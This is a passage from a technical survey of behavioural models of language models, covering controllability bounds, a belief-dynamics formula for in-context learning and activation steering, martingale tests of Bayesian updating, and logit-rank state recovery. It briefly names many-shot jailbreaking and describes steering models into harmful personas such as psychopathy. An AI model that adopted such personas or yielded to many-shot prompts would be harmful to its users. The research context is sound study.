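Nobody can try every message, so Cheng and colleagues sample. They divide the possible values into N bins and ignore any bin that the sampled messages hit with probability below p. The chance that m independent samples all miss a bin of probability p is (1 − p)ᵐ, so the chance of missing any of the N bins is at most N(1 − p)ᵐ. To keep this below δ, it's enough that

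m ≥ ln(δ/N) / ln(1 − p)

with at least N samples in any case. The second bound concerns openings. A value that fewer than a share 1 − α of openings can reach is unlikely to turn up in the reachable sets of many random openings. If the number of openings k satisfies

k ≥ ln(εδ′) / ln(1 − α)

then, with probability at least (1 − δ′)(1 − δ)ᵏ, the values that wrongly survive have a total weight below ε. Each one's weight is the share of openings that can reach it.

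For ten bins, p = 0.05 and δ = 0.001, the first bound requires 180 conversations per opening. With α = 0.1 and both ε and δ′ at 0.05, the second requires 57 openings. Together they require 10,260 conversations and give an overall confidence of about 90%. With δ = 0.05, 104 conversations per opening would be enough, but the overall confidence would fall to 5%, because all 57 estimates have to be right.

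These guarantees need no assumptions about the model, but they depend on which requests the researcher samples. A value is reachable if any sequence of messages can produce it, while the experiment covers only the kinds of request the researcher chose. If a value is missing from the results, those requests rarely produce it, though other requests still might.

### How controllable are language models?

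In the main text experiment, Cheng and colleagues asked three small open models, SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B, for a story with a given formality between 0 and 1. A separate network scored the story's formality. For five turns, the user told the model the requested score, the measured score, and whether the story was too formal or too informal. The researchers counted a value as reached if the measured score was within 0.1 of it. With instructions alone, none of the models was fully controllable after five turns. When the first request included five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B became fully controllable by the fifth turn, but SmolLM3-3B did not.

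A fully controllable model may still not do what the user asks. For example, a user who wants a formality of 0.3 might have to ask for 0.1. Cheng and colleagues measured this gap between request and result. For Qwen3-4B with five examples, the typical gap was 0.09. When Qwen models were tested without examples, larger models reached more of the formality range, but the gap was still about 0.25 at 14 billion parameters, compared with 0.33 for stories of random formality.

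Other attributes gave mixed results. Gemma3-4B was almost perfect at producing an even or odd number on request, or a string of 1 to 10 characters, but it had more trouble producing sentences with a given average word length. Cheng and colleagues' results support the conclusion that controllability varies a great deal with the model, the attribute and the form of the request, which is narrower than their own conclusion that models are seldom controllable even on simple tasks. The text models were all small by current standards, and the improvement with size suggests that larger ones would do better.

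This model has the clearest guarantee for held-out cases of those discussed here, as long as the new openings and requests come from the same distributions. Each user message is also an intervention. The model is less efficient than the others, because mapping one attribute takes thousands of conversations and the resulting set of reachable values has no transition rule for predicting the next reply. Cheng and colleagues also point out that it can't identify the internal cause of a failure.

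Their recorded conversations could support a model with a transition rule, though. When the user said that a story was too formal, the next one was often too informal, especially when the first request had included examples. In the linear recurrence, a negative multiplier produces this overshoot. Researchers could fit the multiplier to the first three turns of many conversations and predict the score at the fifth. If the prediction were more accurate than using either the requested score or the average score, they would have a small behavioural model of how a language model responds to correction.

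## Can a model of beliefs predict how context changes answers?

Examples in a prompt can make a language model easier to steer, as they did in the experiments on story formality. Researchers use the term in-context learning for a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its context while its weights stay fixed. One way to predict how the model's answers will change is to treat each example as evidence and each answer as the expression of a belief. A four-parameter formula based on this idea predicts how many examples it takes to change a model's answers.

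### Examples as evidence

In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) attribute in-context learning to the coherence of training text. A document usually keeps to one subject and style, so a network predicts its tokens better if it infers what kind of document they come from. Xie and colleagues call this hidden property a latent concept. A prompt full of examples resembles a document with a single concept, and the network can infer that concept in the same way. When they trained networks on synthetic documents generated from such concepts, both transformers and an older type of network learned in context.

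*In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* (2023) gives the resulting prediction for an answer y after a context x, which we can write as a sum over concepts c:

p(y | x) = Σ p(y | c) p(c | x)

The belief state is p(c | x), the probability of each concept given the text so far. If there are only two possibilities, a concept c and its absence c′, Bayes' rule gives the odds between them:

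p(c | x) / p(c′ | x) = [p(c) / p(c′)] × [p(x | c) / p(x | c′)]

The posterior odds are the prior odds multiplied by a likelihood ratio, which measures how much better the context fits c than c′. Suppose the odds that an assistant is meant to play a certain character start at 1 to 55, and each example in the context is 1.65 times as likely if the assistant is meant to play that character than if it isn't. After eight examples, the odds are about even, because 1.65⁸ is about 55. In natural logarithms, the prior odds are about −4 and each example adds about 0.5, so eight examples bring the total to about zero.

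### The belief dynamics model

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, extend this sum to activation steering, which changes a model's outputs by adding a chosen vector to its hidden states. Their formula is

L = b + γN^(1−α) + am

where L is the log odds of the concept, b is the log prior odds, N is the number of examples, all of which fit the concept, and m is the strength of steering. The parameters γ and α describe how the evidence grows, and a describes how strongly steering affects the belief.

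A simple Bayesian learner would count every example equally, so the evidence would grow in proportion to N. Earlier experiments on language models had found that the contribution of each further example falls as a power law. If the nth example contributes A/n^α, the total after N examples is roughly A N^(1−α)/(1−α), which gives the evidence term with γ = A/(1−α). The exponent is therefore based on those experiments and does not follow from Bayes' rule.

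The steering term rests on the assumption that the network represents concepts as directions in its hidden states. If a linear probe can compute the log odds of a concept from a hidden state v as w·v plus a constant, then adding m times a vector d to v changes the log odds by m(w·d) in every context. Bigelow and colleagues interpret this shift as a change in the prior.

To turn log odds into a probability, we use the S-shaped logistic function

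p = 1 / (1 + exp(−L))

A small rise in L changes p by about p(1 − p) times that rise. An increase of 0.1 in L therefore adds 0.2 percentage points when p is 2%, but 2.5 points when p is 50%. The midpoint of the curve, where p is 50%, is at L = 0. Solving for N gives

N* = [−(b + am)/γ]^(1/(1−α))

For example, if the unsteered log odds are −4 + 0.5N^0.7, the midpoint is where N^0.7 = 8, at about 19.5 examples. If steering adds 1 to the log odds, the midpoint moves to where N^0.7 = 6, at about 13 examples. If steering subtracts 1, it moves to about 27.

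| Examples | Probability without steering | Probability when steering adds 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| 8 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| 16 | 0.37 | 0.62 |
| 32 | 0.84 | 0.93 |

The answers change quickly between 8 and 32 examples, even though each new example adds less evidence than the one before. The first adds 0.5 to the log odds and the twentieth adds 0.14. *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* suggested that sudden changes in behaviour might come from a search over discrete concepts, but a belief that grows smoothly can also produce them. The midpoint of the change also matters for safety, because users can fill a long prompt with examples of harmful behaviour until the model copies it, which is called many-shot jailbreaking.

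Each new example changes the log odds by γ[(N + 1)^(1−α) − N^(1−α)], where N is the number of examples so far. Because this change depends on N, the state of a dynamical model must include N as well as the log odds.

### Personas and flipped labels

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on five personas that language models normally avoid: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. For each persona, they had 1,000 questions asking whether a statement is something the model would say. For moral nihilism, the statement might be that nothing is really right or wrong. The answer that matched the persona was "yes" for half of the questions and "no" for the other half, so a model that always answered "yes" would match it only half the time.

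The context contained up to 128 earlier questions with matching answers. Bigelow and colleagues computed the steering vector by subtracting the average hidden state for one kind of answer from the average for the other, and added it at the layer where it had the strongest effect in a pilot experiment. For each combination of 25 example counts and 29 steering strengths, they drew 100 random sequences and averaged the probability of the matching answer to a new question. They then fitted the four parameters to the resulting 725 averages for each persona and language model.

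Ten-fold cross-validation tested the formula by leaving out two or three neighbouring steering strengths at a time and predicting their results from a fit to the others. The correlation between predicted and actual probabilities, averaged over the five personas, was 0.98 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B, and 0.97 for Gemma-2-9B. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, took on the personas after only a few examples, and the correlation was again 0.98.

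These correlations somewhat overstate how well the formula predicts the data. Many of the averages lie on a plateau near 1, which almost any rising curve would reproduce, and a correlation can be high even when the predictions are consistently too high or too low. Predicting the midpoint is harder, because the probability changes fastest there. The correlations for the midpoints were 0.97 for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma and 0.91 for Qwen.

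In the flipped-label task, the model had to classify sentences about finance as positive, neutral or negative, but the examples permuted the labels' meanings. The steering vector pointed from the normal labels to the permuted ones. Llama-3.1-8B needed many more examples than it did for the personas, and the held-out correlation was 0.96. The formula's correlation was lower, at 0.87, for traits that the model already tends to express, such as an interest in science or music.

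Steering also has a limited range. The log odds rose roughly linearly with steering strength between −1.5 and 1.5 for moral nihilism, and between −3 and 3 for the three harmful personas. At much larger strengths, the answers approached an even split between "yes" and "no", even after many examples, whereas the formula predicts near certainty. Steering had no clear effect in another model, phi-4-mini.

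Within these limits, the formula is very economical, summarising 725 averages with four numbers. The held-out test is narrow because the left-out steering strengths mostly lie between strengths used in the fit, so smooth interpolation might do nearly as well. Every persona needs its own four parameters, so we can't predict how a model will respond to a new persona without running the experiment again. The formula also fits averages over many contexts better than individual contexts, and it doesn't identify which examples are most persuasive.

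The modeller also chooses the concept. The persona task has only two possible answers, and the language model usually starts out giving the one that doesn't match the persona. A model that inferred "answer like a moral nihilist" from the examples would therefore behave much like one that inferred "give the opposite of the usual answer". The correlation is the same whichever belief we attribute to the model. To tell the two beliefs apart, researchers would have to ask something new after the examples, such as an open question about ethics.

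### Why steering is a harder test than context

An S-shaped response to examples is weak evidence for a belief model. Any system that goes from rarely giving an answer to nearly always giving it will produce a rising curve between 0 and 1, and the formula can fit many such curves because b, γ and α are free to vary. A network could also produce one by copying the pattern of earlier answers, without any concept of the persona.

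The steering results are a stricter test of the model because one extra parameter has to account for the curves at all the other steering strengths. Once we know how much a given strength adds to the log odds with no examples, the formula determines its effect after 8 or 32 examples. This prediction could easily have been wrong, because steering might instead have multiplied the weight of each example. It would then have had no effect without examples and a growing effect as they accumulated.

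Steering might instead have made the model give the persona's answer in a fixed share of cases and answer as before in the rest. In the worked example, a share of 3% would raise the initial probability from about 2% to 5%, just as adding 1 to the log odds does. But it would move the midpoint from 19.5 examples to about 19, whereas adding 1 to the log odds would move it to 13. We can't distinguish these possibilities from context data alone, because they all predict the same unsteered curve.

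Steering changes a hidden state inside the network, so the formula predicts the effect of changing hidden states as well as text. Bigelow and colleagues added the vector at layer 12 in Llama-3.1-8B, and the many nonlinear layers after that could have distorted its effect. If they had added it just before the output, additivity would have been nearly automatic, because the logits are an almost linear function of the last hidden state.

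However, the results don't show that steering changes a prior. Log odds are the sum of a prior term and an evidence term, so raising the prior has exactly the same effect as adding a fixed amount of evidence. The steering vector was also present throughout the computation, including while the network read the examples, whereas a prior is a belief held before the evidence arrives.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, tested what happens when the vector isn't kept in place. They gave models a record of coin tosses and added a vector at its last few positions that made the coin seem more or less biased towards heads. Sixteen new tosses then removed most of the effect. Llama-3.1-8B kept at most 12% of it and Qwen3-8B at most 24%. By comparison, they kept 42% and 43% of the difference between two real records. A neutral passage of the same length left the effect in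 place, so the new evidence was what removed it. But a newer model, Qwen3.8-27B, kept 40% of the effect when the vector covered sixteen positions, more than it kept of the difference between real records. Whether steering acts like an ordinary belief therefore depends on the model and on how the experimenter applies the vector.

### The martingale test

In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) raise the strongest objection to calling any of this Bayesian. They consider exchangeable data, meaning data whose order carries no information, such as tosses of one coin or patients in a clinical trial. Under mild conditions, de Finetti's theorem shows that a system treats data as exchangeable exactly when its predictions are those of some Bayesian learner with a hidden parameter.

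All such learners have the martingale property:

p(Zₙ₊₁ = z | Z₁, …, Zₙ) = p(Zₙ₊ₖ = z | Z₁, …, Zₙ) for every k

The prediction for the next observation must equal the prediction for any later one, averaged over everything the learner thinks might happen in between. This is because imagining observations, such as tosses of a coin, gives the learner no new information.

Suppose a learner who considers every bias equally likely has seen 3 heads in 4 tosses. The probability of heads on the next toss is (3 + 1)/(4 + 2), or 2/3. If the learner imagines one more toss, it comes up heads with probability 2/3, which would raise the prediction to 5/7, and tails with probability 1/3, which would lower it to 4/7. The average is

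(2/3)(5/7) + (1/3)(4/7) = 2/3

so the imagined toss changes nothing on average. If an imagined head instead raised the prediction to 0.8 and an imagined tail lowered it to 0.5, the average would be 0.7. The learner would become more confident in heads because of data it had made up.

A language model fails this test if its predictions drift as it reads its own output. Falck and colleagues gave six models, from Llama 2 7B to GPT-4, sequences of random data, had most of the models continue the sequences many times, and compared the results with continuations from a Bayesian reference model. For coin tosses, most models passed when the continuation was half as long as the data, with GPT-4 the main exception. Failures were more common when the continuation was twice as long as the data. For numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model whose results were shown, except GPT-3.5, clearly failed even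 on short continuations. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on short texts about patients' symptoms and diagnoses.

A model with a 1% chance of going wrong at each step of a continuation has a 63% chance of going wrong somewhere in 100 steps. Falck and colleagues therefore relied mainly on short continuations and removed outliers. They acknowledge that their datasets are small and artificial, but the failures still show that these models are not exactly Bayesian.

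The belief dynamics model doesn't assume that the network does exact Bayesian inference. If the examples are independent given the concept, an exact Bayesian would give the hundredth example as much weight as the first, so α, which sets the discount on later examples, would be zero. The formula adds evidence to a prior, as Bayes' rule does, but the rule doesn't justify the discount. The formula's predictions can still be accurate even if the network isn't Bayesian.

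### Is nearly Bayesian good enough?

Defenders of the Bayesian view have mostly replied that the deviations are small. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, found that models' predictions about biased coins broadly followed Bayesian updates. They attribute most of the errors to poor priors rather than faulty updating. But the effect of a poor prior should fade as evidence accumulates, and *BayesBench* (2026) reports errors that persisted over 100 tosses. Smaller models' estimates often stayed too close to 50%, while larger models' estimates frequently moved towards 0 or 100% when the Bayesian estimate was far from either. The instruction to predict the next flip may partly explain these extreme estimates, since "heads" is the best single guess for a coin that lands heads 75% of the time.

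Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that changing the order of examples changes a model's predictions, which rules out exact Bayesian inference. They measure the gap between the Bayesian prediction and the model's using KL divergence. After 256 coin tosses, the gap was 0.020 bits per toss for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.011 for the 14-billion-parameter version. For comparison, a fair toss carries 1 bit of information. Both figures use the models' probabilities after mixing in 1% of a uniform distribution.

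Chlon and colleagues also tested a non-Bayesian prediction, the share of heads so far. After four tosses, the 7-billion-parameter model was 0.13 bits closer to the Bayesian prediction than to this one. But the share of heads is a poor predictor after only a few tosses, because it gives tails a probability of zero if every toss so far was heads. After 256 tosses, the two predictions are almost identical, so the comparison can't distinguish between them.

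This reply and the martingale test measure different things. Chlon and colleagues score predictions on data that someone else supplies. A model can do well on this score and still drift when it reads its own output. The researchers supplied the examples in the persona experiments, so the relevant test there is whether prediction errors are small. When two copies of a model talk to each other, every message is the model's own output, so failures of the martingale property could accumulate.

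In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with all its earlier answers in the context. Its average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Putting five independently sampled answers in the prompt removed most of the drift. By contrast, longer continuations did worse for coin tosses. Kim and colleagues note that stable averages are necessary but not sufficient for the martingale property. A model stuck repeating its first answer would also have stable averages.

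*Martingale Score* (2025) applies the idea to written reasoning by regressing the change in a stated belief on the belief before it. A Bayesian would already have made any predictable change, so the slope should be zero. A positive slope means the model tends to become more convinced of whatever it believed at the start. As with the drift data, random error in the first measurement pushes the slope downwards, so the score could be near zero even if the model has some of this tendency.

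Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, tested additivity more directly. They measured how likely a model thought each answer was, then showed it a candidate answer from an outside source. In one case, the problem was 4 × 28 + 15, which is 127, and a calculator reported 137. They describe the result as

final log odds = w × prior log odds + evidence

A Bayesian would give the prior log odds a weight, w, of 1. In arithmetic, w was between 0.20 and 0.65 in all nine models measured. With a weight of 0.4, prior log odds of −4 against the calculator's answer would count as only −1.6. The calculator's answer therefore adds evidence and also reduces the weight of the model's prior. In the belief dynamics model, the prior keeps its full weight however many examples are added. The tasks differ, since a calculator's report is a single claim and the personas emerge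 from many examples. But these results suggest that language models simply add new evidence to their prior only in some tasks.

### Equal answers, unequal evidence

Beliefs that give the same answer can also differ in how much new evidence changes them. Someone who has seen 32 heads in 64 tosses and someone who has seen 1 head in 2 both give heads a probability of 50%, but one new toss should move the second person's estimate much further. Li and colleagues call a belief's current prediction its content, and they use "weight" for the number of new observations the belief is worth.

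To measure weight, researchers showed models either a list of 64 tosses or a one-line summary of the counts, followed by 16 new tosses. The list and the summary contain the same evidence, so a Bayesian would give both a weight of 64. Across nine models with 8 to 397 billion parameters, the weight ranged from 20 to 53 for the list and from 9 to 151 for the summary. The largest models were no closer to 64 than the smallest.

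Suppose half of the 64 tosses were heads, and so are 12 of the 16 new ones. A Bayesian would then estimate the chance of heads at 55%. Someone who gave the 64 tosses the weight of 20 would say 61%, and someone who gave them the weight of 151 would say 52%. Li and colleagues paired lists and summaries that led to the same estimate before the new tosses. After those tosses, the estimates diverged in five of the six models they ran locally.

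A behavioural model whose state is only the current belief can't distinguish a list of tosses from a summary when both lead to the same estimate, even though the estimates will differ after the same new tosses. The belief dynamics model avoids part of this problem by including the number of examples, but it can't convert a summary of 64 tosses into an equivalent number of examples. A modeller would need separate parameters for each format, and perhaps for each wording of the question, since Li and colleagues found that the wording changed the weights too.

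Most of the difference disappears when models reason in writing before they answer. Three of the models wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and answered from the total, and the 64 tosses were then worth 58 to 67 in either format. If a model miscounted, its answer followed the wrong count. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) found a similar contrast in a game of twenty questions and a task of classifying invented proteins. Models generally violated Bayes' rule when they answered directly, but modern reasoning models could calculate the exact probabilities in the simpler protein tasks. When they could also run code, they came close to the correct probabilities even where no exact formula was available. When a model reasons this way, a behavioural modeller can read much of the state in the text.

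## Can a small state-space model be recovered from output probabilities?

With access to the logits, researchers can derive the state from a language model's outputs instead of choosing it in advance. For several open models, a state of a few hundred numbers reproduces a good part of the next-token predictions on short texts. But the remaining error shrinks slowly as the state grows, and even a small state can require a very large transition rule.

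### A table of pasts and futures

To find such a state, researchers record how a language model responds to many possible continuations of a text and look for a shorter description of the record. In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (2026), which first appeared as a preprint in October 2025, Golowich, Liu and Shetty arrange the responses in a table that they call the extended logit matrix. Each row is a past text h, or history. Each column combines a continuation f, or future, with one candidate z for the token after it. The entry is the mean-centred logit of z once the model has read h followed by f:

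L(h, (f, z)) = log p(z | h, f) − average of log p(z′ | h, f) over all tokens z′

Centring subtracts the same number from every token's score, so it doesn't change the softmax probabilities. If two tokens have probabilities 0.88 and 0.12, their log probabilities are −0.13 and −2.12, which average about −1.12. Subtracting that average gives centred logits of about 1 and −1.

A complete row is enough to continue its history. The columns for the empty future give the probabilities of the first new token, the columns for that token give the probabilities of the second, and so on.

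A table has rank d if every row is a weighted sum of the same d rows and no smaller set would do. Then d weights describe any history, and applying them to the d reference rows gives the logits for any future. The weights are therefore a state in the sense used for behavioural models, and each entry in the table is the dot product of a vector for the past and a vector for the future. The smallest d that works for all histories and futures is the model's logit rank.

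Nearly every language model already has this structure for a single next token, because its last step multiplies the final hidden state by a vector for each token in the vocabulary. But this places no useful limit on the rank of the table for longer futures. For example, a model could read ten random binary digits, then ten more, and write 1 if the two strings match and 0 if they don't. Its answer depends on one number, the difference between the two logits. Yet a table of that number, with a row for each possible first string and a column for each possible second string, has one value on the diagonal and another everywhere else, so its rank is 1,024, the number of possible strings. If a real model's table has low rank, this is an additional fact about its behaviour that doesn't follow from its last step.

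### The dynamical model behind a low-rank table

Golowich and colleagues prove that a low-rank table is equivalent to a simple dynamical model. They adapt it from the input-switched affine network, which Foerster and colleagues proposed in 2017 as an interpretable kind of recurrent network. The version that can change over time has two equations:

zₜ ~ softmax(Bₜ xₜ₋₁)
xₜ = A(zₜ, t) xₜ₋₁

The state xₜ is a vector of d numbers. The readout matrix Bₜ turns it into one logit for each token, and the softmax, the only nonlinear part of the model, converts the logits into probabilities for sampling the next token zₜ. Multiplying the state by a d × d matrix A(zₜ, t) then gives the next state. The model has a separate matrix for each combination of token and step.

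The theorem applies to texts of a fixed length T. A language model can be written in this form with d dimensions if and only if the table with one row for each history of t tokens has rank at most d for every t up to T.

One direction follows from multiplying matrices. If the state after a history is x, then after a future of k tokens the logits are B A(f_k) … A(f₁) x. For any given future, this is a fixed matrix times x, so the d numbers in x determine the whole row. Centring preserves this property because the average of the logits is also linear in x. Uncentred log-probabilities don't have this property because their normalising term isn't linear in x.

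For the other direction, we choose d reference histories of each length so that every other row of that length is a weighted sum of theirs. The state is the list of weights that produces the current history's row. When token z arrives, we append it to each reference history, which gives d histories one token longer. Their rows are weighted sums of the reference rows for the new length, and these weights form the matrix A(z, t). The columns for the empty future give the readout. This construction needs only logits, but a different choice of reference histories would give different state vectors for the same behaviour.

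A version with the same matrices at every step can produce the same texts, but it may need T times as many dimensions.

### A two-dimensional example

Suppose the vocabulary contains only 0 and 1, and the state is the pair (x, 1), starting at x = 0. The logit of 0 is x and the logit of 1 is −x. The matrices are the same at every step:

A(0) = [½, 1; 0, 1]
A(1) = [½, −1; 0, 1]

A semicolon separates the rows. Reading a 0 changes x to x/2 + 1, and reading a 1 changes it to x/2 − 1. The model therefore tends to repeat its recent tokens. A run of 0s moves x from 0 to 1, 1.5, 1.75 and on towards 2, so the gap between the two logits approaches 4.

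The table gives the logit of 0 for each history of two tokens, followed by three possible futures:

| History | x | Empty future | Future 0 | Future 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.75 | −0.25 |
| 01 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.75 | −1.25 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.25 | −0.75 |
| 11 | −1.5 | −1.5 | 0.25 | −1.75 |

The rank is 2. The last three entries in each row are x times (1, ½, ½) plus (0, 1, −1), so two vectors generate all four rows. One vector isn't enough, because the first two rows are not multiples of each other. Including the logits of 1 doesn't raise the rank, because they are the negatives of these entries. Longer futures don't raise it either, because after k more tokens the logit is x/2ᵏ plus a number that depends only on the future.

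The row for 01 also equals one third of the row for 00 plus two thirds of the row for 11. Someone who knew these weights could predict how the model continues 01 without showing it that text. Every history of a given length leads to a different x, so the exact Markov chain would need a separate state for each history, whereas this model needs only two dimensions.

Golowich and colleagues show that some behaviours with long memories have low rank. Suppose a model writes random binary digits and then, with occasional errors, the parity of a fixed selection of them. Only the parity so far matters, so two dimensions are enough. Copying a string of n random digits takes n + 1 dimensions, one for each digit and one that is always 1. But judging whether two such strings match takes 2ⁿ dimensions, as in the earlier example, so low rank does restrict what a model can do.

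Temperature does not change the rank, because dividing every logit by T divides the whole table by T. Matrices recovered at one temperature can be used at another just by rescaling the readout. This is true of any softmax sampler, as is the escape law for repetition loops, so it is not evidence for the theory.

### How the singular values fall

The full table has a row for every possible text, so researchers can measure only samples of it. Golowich and colleagues used two OLMo models, with about 1 and 7 billion parameters, along with small versions of Llama and Gemma, and Mamba, which isn't a transformer. For the main experiments, they took about 10,000 histories and 10,000 futures from Wikipedia. The histories were 50 to 200 characters long, so a typical entry joins a sentence or two from one article to a fragment of another. With a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, even this sample would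 have 10¹³ entries, so for each future they kept only the 50 tokens to which the model gave the highest probability when it was given that future without a history.

No real table of this kind has exactly low rank, so we ask how closely a low-rank table can approximate it. Any table can be written as a sum of rank-one tables whose sizes, in decreasing order, are its singular values σ₁, σ₂, …. The squares of the singular values add up to the sum of the squared entries. Keeping the r largest rank-one tables gives the best rank-r approximation, and its squared error is the sum of the squares of the remaining singular values.

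The singular values approximately followed a power law, σᵢ ≈ C i^(−α). The exponent α was 0.536 for OLMo-7b and 0.374 for OLMo-1b before any training.

These two values lie on opposite sides of one half. The squares are proportional to i^(−2α), and the sum of such a series is finite only if α is greater than one half. In that case, a fixed number of dimensions captures any given share of the total, however many histories and futures we add. If α is below one half, the total keeps growing with the table, and the number of dimensions needed grows in proportion. With an exponent of 0.374, capturing 90% would always take about two thirds of the dimensions the table could have.

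The exponent stayed roughly the same in sub-tables with up to 16 times fewer entries, apart from the drop as the rank approaches the size of the table. Golowich and colleagues conclude that the law would probably hold for much larger tables. They contrast the result with a table of random numbers, whose singular values would all be about the same size. The untrained network is a better comparison, since it shows that the architecture alone does not produce an exponent above one half.

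They also measured the error of low-rank approximations at different points in OLMo-1b's training. The error dropped sharply early on, then rose slowly towards its final value. They do not know why, but the network may first learn coarse regularities, which fit into a few dimensions, and later learn finer distinctions that need more. If so, a behavioural model of this kind would fit worse as the language model improved.

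### How small is the state?

An exponent above one half guarantees that the number of dimensions needed is finite, but it may still be enormous. After r dimensions, the share of the squared singular values left unexplained is roughly

r^(1 − 2α)

For OLMo-7b this is r^(−0.072). For 10% to remain, r has to be about 10^(1/0.072), or 10^13.9. Adding up the series more precisely gives about 4 × 10¹³. This figure is extrapolated from the fitted exponent and assumes that the law holds at every rank, but the measured tables had only about 10,000 singular values. Golowich and colleagues prove in an appendix the standard result that the relative error of the best rank-r approximation is of the order of r^(1/2 − α), and squaring this gives the expression above.

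The same arithmetic gives very different answers for their other exponents:

| Model | Text | Exponent α | Dimensions that leave 10% unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7b | Wikipedia | 0.536 | 4 × 10¹³ |
| OLMo-1b | Web pages | 0.539 | 4 × 10¹² |
| OLMo-1b | Wikipedia | 0.561 | 9 × 10⁷ |
| Mamba-1.4b | Wikipedia | 0.563 | 5 × 10⁷ |
| Gemma-1b | Wikipedia | 0.565 | 3 × 10⁷ |
| Llama-1b | Wikipedia | 0.573 | 4 × 10⁶ |
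| OLMo-1b | Computer code | 0.589 | 2 × 10⁵ |
| OLMo-1b | Mathematics | 0.590 | 2 × 10⁵ |
| OLMo-1b | Scientific papers | 0.598 | 7 × 10⁴ |

A small error in the exponent changes the result by orders of magnitude. The fits also leave out the largest singular value. If it accounted for half of the total, OLMo-7b would need 3 billion dimensions instead of 40 trillion. But Golowich and colleagues found that the exponent tends to fall slightly as the table grows, and at 0.52 the requirement would be about 6 × 10²⁴ dimensions. These figures are therefore too unstable to estimate the size of any model's state, but they do show that an exponent just above one half is weak evidence for a small state.

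The results look much better when we measure the error in probabilities. Golowich and colleagues converted each low-rank table back to next-token probabilities and calculated their average KL divergence from the model's own. As the rank rose from 5 to 500, the divergence for OLMo-7b fell along a power law, from several tenths to roughly 0.1. At a divergence of 0.1, the approximation typically gives the model's tokens about 10% less probability than the model does, which would be a good fit for many purposes.

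The two measures disagree partly because they penalise different errors. An error of 2 in the logit of a token with a probability of one in a million adds 4 to the squared error but hardly changes the probabilities. KL divergence is the more relevant measure for predicting what a language model will write. Small errors accumulate over a long text, though. A divergence of 0.1 per token adds up to 10 over 100 tokens, so the two models' probabilities for the same passage typically differ by a factor of about 22,000.

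The KL results are also limited to the 50 tokens that are likely after the future alone, so they may miss a name that is likely only because of the history. A separate test with 50 random tokens per future gave a similar curve. The low-rank tables were fitted to the same entries used to judge them, and the histories were too short to show how many dimensions a long argument or conversation would need.

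A short state also doesn't guarantee a small model. An input-switched network with 500 dimensions has a matrix of 250,000 numbers for each token. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, that makes 25 billion numbers for every step, more than three times as many as OLMo-7b has weights. The matrices may have enough in common to be compressed, but low logit rank alone doesn't imply that they do.

### Predicting one prompt from others

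If the table has approximately low rank, it should be possible to predict how a model continues one text from how it continues others, as in the example with 01. Golowich and colleagues tested this on OLMo-1b with a procedure they call LinGen. They took 40,000 histories and 10,000 futures from Wikipedia, each at most 30 tokens long. For a new target text, they used regression to find the weights v that best reproduced the target's row from the other histories' rows. They then generated a continuation one token at a time:

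zₜ ~ softmax(Σ v(h) L(h, z₁ … zₜ₋₁)), with the sum over all 40,000 histories

At each step, OLMo-1b processes each history followed by the continuation so far. The procedure sums the resulting logits using the fixed weights, samples a token, and appends it to the continuation. The model never receives the target during this stage.

Golowich and colleagues generated five continuations of 15 tokens for each of 50 targets. At every position, they calculated the KL divergence between LinGen's next-token probabilities and those that OLMo-1b gave when it read the target itself. In a harder version, they shuffled all the tokens among the histories, and did the same for the futures, so that the weights came entirely from nonsense. The table shows the average divergence, summed over the 15 positions:

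| Method | Ordinary histories | Shuffled histories |
|---|---|---|
| LinGen | 2.85 | 4.95 |
| LinGen with weights fitted only to the first next token | 10.79 | 14.41 |
| OLMo-1b reading only the last five tokens | 17.77 | 17.56 |
| OLMo-1b from an earlier stage of training | 6.46 | 6.55 |

LinGen was closer to the finished model than the same network was at the end of its first stage of training. With ordinary histories, the divergence was 0.19 per token. When the target was the start of an article about a radio station in Oklahoma, LinGen continued with details about the station's owner and the other station whose programmes it carried. With shuffled histories, the continuations still used information from the target but were less fluent, and one described the station as "a reading of a Victim News radio station".

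In the second row, the most informative comparison, weights fitted only to the first next token predicted that token well but quickly became inaccurate on later ones. Two histories can therefore lead to the same immediate prediction but differ in what they imply for later tokens, like the lists and summaries of coin tosses in the experiments on beliefs. A state has to capture these differences, and LinGen's weights mostly do.

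This tests held-out prediction, because the continuations were not among the futures used to fit the weights. But it does not extend to new prompts, because the researchers first had to record OLMo-1b's logits for the target followed by each of the 10,000 futures to find the weights. They suggest that a different, perhaps weaker, model could supply the weights, but leave this for later work.

LinGen also isn't a small model. It has 40,000 weights for each target and runs the original network 40,000 times per token. Its success means that the row for a new text is close to a linear combination of 40,000 others, which could be true even if the state had thousands of dimensions. LinGen doesn't use the matrices A either. The network itself updates the logits each time a token is added to the histories. LinGen therefore provides evidence that linear relationships between histories persist as the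 text continues, which any input-switched model requires, but it doesn't test a recovered transition rule.

### Relationships that hold across models

The relationships between histories could also depend on the particular futures chosen. To check this, Golowich and colleagues compared the low-rank approximations for ordinary and shuffled futures. Each approximation defines a subspace, the set of directions in which the histories differ. The two subspaces overlapped far more than random subspaces of the same dimension would. This explains how weights fitted to nonsense could produce readable text.

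The subspaces of different trained models also overlapped substantially, including those of Mamba and the transformers. They overlapped much less with the subspace of the untrained OLMo-1b, though still slightly more than chance. The relationships are thus partly a property of the texts, and networks with different designs learn some of the same ones.

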